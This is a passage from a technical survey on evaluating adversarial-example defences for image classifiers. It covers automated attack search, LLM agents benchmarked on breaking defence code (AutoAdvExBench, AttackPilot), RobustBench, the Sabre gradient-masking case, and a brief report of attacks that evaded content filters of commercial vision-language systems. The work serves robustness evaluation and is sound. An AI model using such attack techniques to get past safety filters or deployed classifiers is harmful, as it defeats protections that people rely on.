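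Some of the program's choices resemble an expert's. Against thermometer encoding, for example, BPDA left 18.5% accuracy with the identity function as the stand-in, but only 3.7% with a small trained network. Against the detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", the search picked a fairly weak form of PGD, which worked because the detector reacts to the overconfident predictions that stronger attacks produce. This attack reduced accuracy to 3.1%, though the hand-made attack had reduced it to 0%.

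The detector-based defence in the table allows a closer comparison with human work. The defence's designers had reduced its accuracy to 36.9% with their own attack, and to 31.6% by adding black-box attacks. The search did slightly worse with three attacks and better with eight, although its building blocks did not include the designers' method. Even so, Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that automation could not yet invent truly new attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had said something similar.

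Other tools automate a narrower set of choices. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a different program with almost the same name. It records which starting directions led to successful attacks on a model and favours them in later restarts. It also stops attacking images whose loss stays low, to save steps for easier ones. On nearly 50 models, it found lower accuracies than earlier methods with about a tenth of the steps.

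Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built sets of attacks by repeatedly adding the attack that helped most per extra step. They ran these sets unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of them. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, automated the choice of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for a minimum-norm attack, which then found smaller perturbations on 12 robust models. Neither tool alters the defended network, so a component that blocks gradients can still defeat both.

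### AutoAdvExBench

An agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write an attack that is on nobody's list. To measure how well such agents do, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, assembled a benchmark of published defences. They began with nearly all the papers uploaded to a large preprint server in ten years:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| All subjects | 612,495 |
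| Possibly about adversarial examples, according to a simple text classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defence, according to GPT-4o | 1,652 |
| Definitely a defence, with public code, and different from the others | 211 |
| Code that the researchers could get to run | 46 |

The 46 papers correspond to 40 code repositories and 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version. The researchers spent a few hours on each candidate, and 78% of the 211 failed at this last stage, mostly because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. These failures make the papers' results hard for outsiders to check, but they don't show that the results are wrong.

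The benchmark also contains 24 defences from the literature that were rewritten for a Google self-study course to be as short and readable as possible. Comparing the two groups shows how much of the difficulty comes from messy research code.

For each defence, the agent gets the code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return an altered version of each image. The ℓ∞ bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on the original images. Under this rule, some good attacks count as failures. One agent reduced a TRADES model's accuracy from 85.4% to 57.2%, but success required less than 42.7%. A stronger attack would probably have gained little, since the five adversarially trained networks in Yao and colleagues' comparison all kept at least 57% accuracy under both AutoAttack and the search. Carlini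 and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the remaining accuracy of every defence instead of a single success rate.

Models that received a defence's paper and code and wrote an attack in one go broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts. The researchers then built an agent that works through four steps. The table shows the number of real implementations, out of 51, on which the agent reached each step.

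| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Run FGSM, to check that the gradient is useful | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first step, usually because the defence processed images with ordinary Python code that was hard to convert. Other failures came from components without a useful derivative. In one case, the agent declared the gradient to be the sum of the input pixels, which ran without an error but gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that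 version doesn't have.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the real implementations but only 13 of the 24 teaching versions, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the teaching versions. Success on the clean teaching versions therefore poorly predicted success on real code.

The conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores:

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
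|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the teaching versions but more than twice as successful on the real ones. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. There appear to be no published scores for newer models, and Talluri was still citing the preprint's figures in April 2026.

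### AttackPilot

*AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built mainly to find out what a model reveals about its training data. In a small additional experiment, the agent started with a working PGD script and could edit it to attack five image classifiers. The agent did not know that all five had been adversarially trained.

The agent adjusted settings such as the number of steps and added momentum. On CIFAR-10, these changes reduced accuracy from 45.0% to 7.1%. Accuracy also fell below 10% on three of the other four datasets, but stayed at 36.9% on AFAD, a set of face photographs labelled by age. When the agent tried to turn PGD into Carlini and Wagner's more advanced attack, it introduced many bugs and failed.

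The drop on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly large for adversarial training, since better attacks have hardly lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network. Wu and colleagues may have started with a very weak PGD script or trained a less robust model. They also give no perturbation bound for this experiment, so if the agent was free to raise ε along with the other settings, part of the drop could come from larger perturbations. A separate check of the saved images, like the one described for the multi-resolution self-ensemble, would show whether this happened.

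### What an automated failure is worth

Anyone can check a successful automated attack by running the altered images through the defence, without having to trust the program that found it. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. The table compares the best result of any agent in the *AutoAdvExBench* preprint with the best hand-made attack described earlier.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Best agent | Best hand-made attack |
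|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| Multi-resolution self-ensemble | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

The benchmark's copies of these defences may differ from the ones people attacked, so small differences in the results mean little. But anyone who had relied on the agents would have judged the self-ensemble almost perfectly robust.

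An automated attack's failure is no evidence of robustness if the agent never got the defence to run. A failed search that tried many working attacks provides some evidence, although the result can depend on the time limit. Yao and colleagues normally allowed each attack at most three seconds per image, which left the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network with 63.6% accuracy. With 30 seconds, the search reduced accuracy to 17.7%.

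Even a failure without such faults is only as informative as the tool's success rate on defences that can be broken. Suppose that 80% of new defences are breakable and that an agent breaks 40% of those. After it fails on a new defence, the probability that the defence is breakable is still

0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2) = 71%

If the agent broke 90% of breakable defences, the same calculation would give 29%. The 37% from the conference version can't be used as this success rate because it is a share of all 51 implementations, including adversarially trained models that nobody has broken.

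Memorised attacks can make an agent's success rate on the benchmark look too high. Researchers have published attacks on several of the benchmark's defences, and a language model may have seen those papers or their code in training. For example, an agent might break 90% of breakable old defences, partly from memory, but only 50% of breakable new ones. If 80% of new defences are breakable, one that the agent fails to break still has a 67% chance of being breakable, not the 29% implied by the agent's success rate on old defences.

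Carlini and colleagues found little sign of this problem in early 2025. Giving a model the paper that described the attack did not significantly raise its success rate. The agents also failed to break the defences "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" and error-correcting codes, although hand-made attacks on both had been public since 2020. But a more capable model could make better use of the same paper, so the finding may not hold for later agents.

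Testing on defences published after a model's training data ends would give a fairer success rate, and Carlini and colleagues suggest adding new defences to the benchmark as they appear. For a single defence, an evaluator can also apply the binarization test to the agent's final attack. This test plants new adversarial examples in the network, which the agent can't have read about.

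## How far published figures can be trusted

Readers can rarely repeat the evaluation behind a published robust accuracy, so the best guide to its reliability is what other researchers found when they repeated earlier evaluations. The first large test was in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors of adversarial examples and evaded all of them with new attack losses. Four later studies re-evaluated groups of defences.

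| Study | Defences | How the researchers chose them | Outcome | Typical fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | recent proposals | all evaded | not comparable |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | every white-box claim without a certificate at one conference | 6 broken completely, 1 in part | the six fell to 9% accuracy or less |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 49 deterministic models | models they could obtain or retrain | 48 below the published figure | median 3.9 points, over 10 points for 13 models |
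| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | to illustrate different ideas | all weakened | mostly to the level of the same model without the defence |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | defences that adapt at prediction time | all below the published figure, 5 no better than the classifier they protect | median 12.6 points, over 35 points for 4 defences |

These results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. Researchers prefer to attack defences they expect to break, and a failed attack seldom becomes a paper. Suppose 40 of 100 defences are breakable and attackers can usually identify them from warning signs in the papers. If they attack 20 and break 19, the published record shows a 95% failure rate when the true rate is 40%. The published rate could also be too low, because nobody can attack a defence whose code no longer runs.

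The 2018 study comes closest to a complete count. Its figure of seven out of nine is 78%, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 97%. The rows also overlap; k-Winners-Take-All, for example, appears in both 2020 studies. "Failure" covers everything from losing a few points of robustness to losing all of it.

The record does show that the size of the fall depends heavily on the kind of defence.

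### Why adversarial training has lasted

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed it at 44.04%. No stronger attack was on record, even though researchers commonly test new attacks on this network and on one trained with TRADES, according to Croce and colleagues, who built the leaderboard. They add that some attacks may by now be overfitted to those two models.

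Newer adversarially trained networks have been just as stable. For eleven of the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, the designers ran an additional targeted attack beside AutoAttack, and it lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points. On ImageNet, the choice between PGD and AutoAttack matters somewhat more. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports accuracy under both attacks for a set of leaderboard models, measured on the same 1,000 images. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. Reporting only PGD would have overstated these models' robustness, but by far less than the evaluations of thermometer encoding or PixelDefend did.

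Published figures for adversarial training tend to be more reliable, mainly because the method adds no component that could obstruct an attack, so a standard attack does nearly as well as one designed for the network. Training also has the same aim as testing. PGD attacks the network throughout training, and the loss can fall only if the network resists the attack better or the attack gets worse at finding perturbations that work. The second outcome is usually unlikely when PGD takes several steps, but the masked TRADES models and the unconventional variants that did badly in 2020 show that calling a method adversarial training doesn't guarantee reliable figures.

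These figures are not proven exact, because the networks have no robustness certificates. One leaderboard entry allows a direct check because it is a small network trained to be verifiable, with 44.73% clean accuracy. A verifier proved 32.24% of the test images robust, and 32.64% were still correctly classified after AutoAttack, so AutoAttack missed at most 0.4% of the images on this network. The result may not carry over to larger networks trained without verification in mind, but it is what one would expect if AutoAttack works well on networks whose gradients are not masked.

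### What RobustBench admits and records

RobustBench relies on this stability. It accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

1. Their gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
2. They give the same output every time for the same image.
3. They run no optimisation loop while predicting.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences outside these limits often obstruct gradient-based attacks without becoming much more robust. They exclude randomised models because EOT doesn't always overcome the noise in the gradients, and because robust accuracy means something different for such models. No standard attack works reliably across randomised models, so each would need its own. The organisers accept that their rules may exclude a good defence and intend to relax them if a reliable standard test appears.

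The organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. AutoAttack also raises a flag when its result looks doubtful, mainly when the gradient-free Square Attack succeeds on images that the white-box attacks missed. The organisers then try further attacks and invite others to do the same. For 31 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, most of them older, the flag's status is "Unknown".

RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. For k-Winners-Take-All, 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of Auto-PGD reduced the figure from 18.50% to 7.40%. The best known accuracy is lower than the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 98 models, but by more than one percentage point for only four, all of which have an unusual component. The two figures are equal for the other 82 models, which may only mean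 that nobody has submitted a better attack.

Three of those four add a component to an already adversarially trained network. Two use MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small deviations of the network's internal values from their average, and the third uses SODEF's differential-equation layer. RobustBench lists another MeanSparse model for CIFAR-100.

| Addition | Dataset | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
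|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case, AutoAttack showed a gain over the original network, but a better attack reduced the model's accuracy below that network's. The better attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and AutoAttack combined with perturbations computed on the original network for SODEF. An addition that raises a good model's AutoAttack score by a few points therefore needs testing with an adaptive attack before it counts as progress.

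The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 is 73.71%, from the model by Bartoldson and colleagues, which has 93.68% clean accuracy. The 75.28% figure for the MeanSparse version is out of date.

In Bunzel's collection, the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet at 4/255 is 62.12%, from a large Swin transformer that also uses MeanSparse and has 78.80% clean accuracy. BPDA lowered the scores of the three versions for smaller images by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar drop would bring this model to 59% or 60%, so its score is best read as provisional.

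### The cost in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is easy to measure, and there is little reason to doubt the published figures. But papers on robust models rarely state what an undefended model achieves on the same images. In July 2026, Bunzel made that comparison for the 186 models in *VanillaBench*. The table gives the gap in clean accuracy in percentage points. The middle column compares models only with undefended networks of exactly the same architecture, where a published figure exists.

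| Dataset and bound | Average gap to the best undefended model | Average gap to the same architecture | Most robust model's gap to the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 12.2 |

No robust model matched the best undefended model's accuracy on clean images. A gap of a few percentage points can mean many more errors. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model mislabels 6.3% of clean images and the best undefended model mislabels 0.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors.

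The middle column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best undefended models often have stronger designs. The estimate is still approximate because Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from published sources with different training methods, and exact matches exist for only 90 of the 186 models. For the large networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 list, he had to use a related architecture.

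How much clean accuracy a model gives up for robustness also depends on the method. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, reaches 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.71% under the strongest known attack. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leading model's, but its robust accuracy is 4.0 points lower. The better choice depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

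### Sabre

Published figures can be far from the truth even at a leading venue, as happened with Sabre, a defence that filters an image before passing it to a classifier. The Sabre paper, accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against earlier defences.

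Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out results for the Sabre defense that no correct evaluation could produce. Its reported accuracy was about 92.7% at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture solid grey. On a speech dataset, its accuracy was 83.6% without an attack and 95.7% under the PGD attack. The Sabre paper's comparison with earlier work was also wrong, giving adversarial training on MNIST about 30% accuracy at ε = 0.3 when the usual figure is around 90%. Carlini gave GPT-4 a standard evaluation checklist and images of the suspicious passages, and it identified the first two problems.

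One line of code caused the gradient masking in Sabre's evaluation. It wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, a method normally used to overcome masking, with the identity function as the approximation. The filter was already differentiable, so the wrapper replaced a useful gradient with a poor one. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Sabre's designers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one:

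| Version | Why PGD failed | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | unnecessary BPDA | removed it | 0% |
| Second | a rounding function with a misleading gradient | added BPDA | 0% |
| Third | rounding to eight levels, with zero gradient | left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | steps along the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | reversed the direction of the steps | 4% |

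The second version used a rounding function meant to work with backpropagation. Between jumps, though, the function's output fell slightly as its input rose, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. On MNIST, this version rounded every pixel to black or white, which does give some protection. The attack succeeded only 21% of the time there, but an earlier study had reported a 13% success rate against the same rounding without Sabre.

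The designers replied that they had understood "adaptive attack" to mean the strongest of several existing attacks, and that they had left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. They said accuracy was higher under attack because the filter also removes noise from clean inputs. They accepted the theoretical point about the bound of 0.5 but said that an attack might not find the perturbations. Because an attack can indeed miss perturbations that exist, their figure could not count as robust accuracy.

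Some questions remain open. Carlini himself trained the CIFAR-10 model for the second break because the designers had not yet provided one. He also reports that they never checked the adversarial examples he sent them for the fourth version. But the first break used the designers' own evaluation code, and by his account they acknowledged the break. A reviewer could have found the problem without any code, by checking whether accuracy rose under attack or stayed high even with a very large perturbation bound.

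### A new claim: oscillatory predictive learning

The same checks apply to a claim that nobody appears to have re-evaluated yet. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Both figures exceed those of the best adversarially trained models. The network saw no adversarial examples in training, which took about 358 times less computation than training the CIFAR-10 leader.

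The network, called AKOrN, replaces ordinary neurons with oscillators, which behave like small compass needles. Each oscillator turns in response to the image and to its neighbours, in three blocks of three steps. If a perturbation disturbs a few oscillators, the others should pull them back into alignment. Before learning the classes, the network learns to predict one altered version of an image from another. The oscillators start in random positions, so the network can classify the same image differently from one run to the next.

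Habibi and colleagues tested more thoroughly than many designers. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for random models, averaged gradients over 20 draws, and trained the main model five times, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. They also tried PGD, Square Attack and a transfer attack from a ResNet-50:

| Attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AKOrN alone | AKOrN with predictive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
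| None | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack, random version | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | – | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | – | 81.81% |
| PGD transferred from a ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

The last row contradicts the headline figure of 76.63%. It shows that robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained model. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer result is lower and that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce accuracy further, but keep 76.63% as their main result.

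The figure would fall again if an image counted as robust only when it survived both attacks. AutoAttack lowered the model's accuracy by 10.2 points, and the transfer attack lowered it by 16.2. If the two attacks fooled entirely different images, 60.4% would survive both. The combined accuracy therefore lies between 60.4% and 70.6%, apart from small differences between random runs.

The relative strength of the attacks is also a warning sign. For AKOrN alone, the white-box attack did more damage than the transfer attack, as it should. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 under the transfer attack. Much of the apparent gain may come from gradients that are harder for an attack to use.

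Two other results need an explanation. When each needle could turn in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy dropped to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the extra freedom lets perturbations escape the pull of the neighbouring needles, but the larger version may simply give PGD better gradients. Their appendix also lists two training runs with identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. The difference could come from a mistake in the table or from the kind of instability that Li and colleagues found in TRADES.

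The paper has no attack designed for the oscillators, no curve showing that accuracy reaches zero as ε grows, and no rule for how many tries the attacker gets. PGD averaged over only five draws per step. Accuracy under PGD was still falling slightly, from 76.51% after 50 steps to 76.10% after 100. Habibi and colleagues read the steady decline as a sign of informative gradients, but it also means the search had not quite finished.

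The easiest next step would be to attack a version that starts from fixed needle positions. That version scored 76.81% in the paper's own tests, and all four attacks in the standard AutoAttack could be run on it. A stronger test would start a white-box attack from perturbations computed on a similar network, such as the four-dimensional one. Using a similar surrogate caused the largest drop for the multi-resolution self-ensemble.

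If accuracy under such attacks stayed near 70%, and the method also passed the binarization test, the result would be notable because the method needs so little training computation. If accuracy fell below about 40%, that would suggest that the oscillators mainly obstruct attacks rather than make the network robust. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence supports only an upper bound of 70.6% on robust accuracy, which is not enough to claim that the method has overtaken adversarial training.

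### Two views of progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that even robustness to norm-bounded perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains "largely unsolved to this day", and they partly blame weak evaluations for the slow progress. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, have broken many of the defences discussed here, so they have seen more failures than most researchers. The paper is mainly about language models, where attackers face no agreed bound and success is harder to define. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot solve the simple, well-defined problem, they have little hope of solving the harder one. As with earlier defences, the original evaluations of language-model defences have overestimated their robustness.

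The weakness also affects commercial vision-language systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) fooled them by using ordinary PGD on public image models. In tests, its attacks made the systems misidentify people and evaded content filters, with success rates of 22% to 100%.

The evidence for progress comes from the leaderboard. The best known CIFAR-10 accuracy under perturbations of about 8/255 was 44.0% for the 2018 paper by Mądry and colleagues. It rose to 59.5% with a model from 2019, 65.9% in 2020, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. These gains have held up under the attacks that refuted many other claims, and clean accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 93.7%.

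Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, which is real progress. But the leading model still fails on more than a quarter of the images, at a perturbation size where Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%. Progress has also slowed and now takes more resources. The leader, from 2024, was trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and no newer model ranked above it in April 2026.
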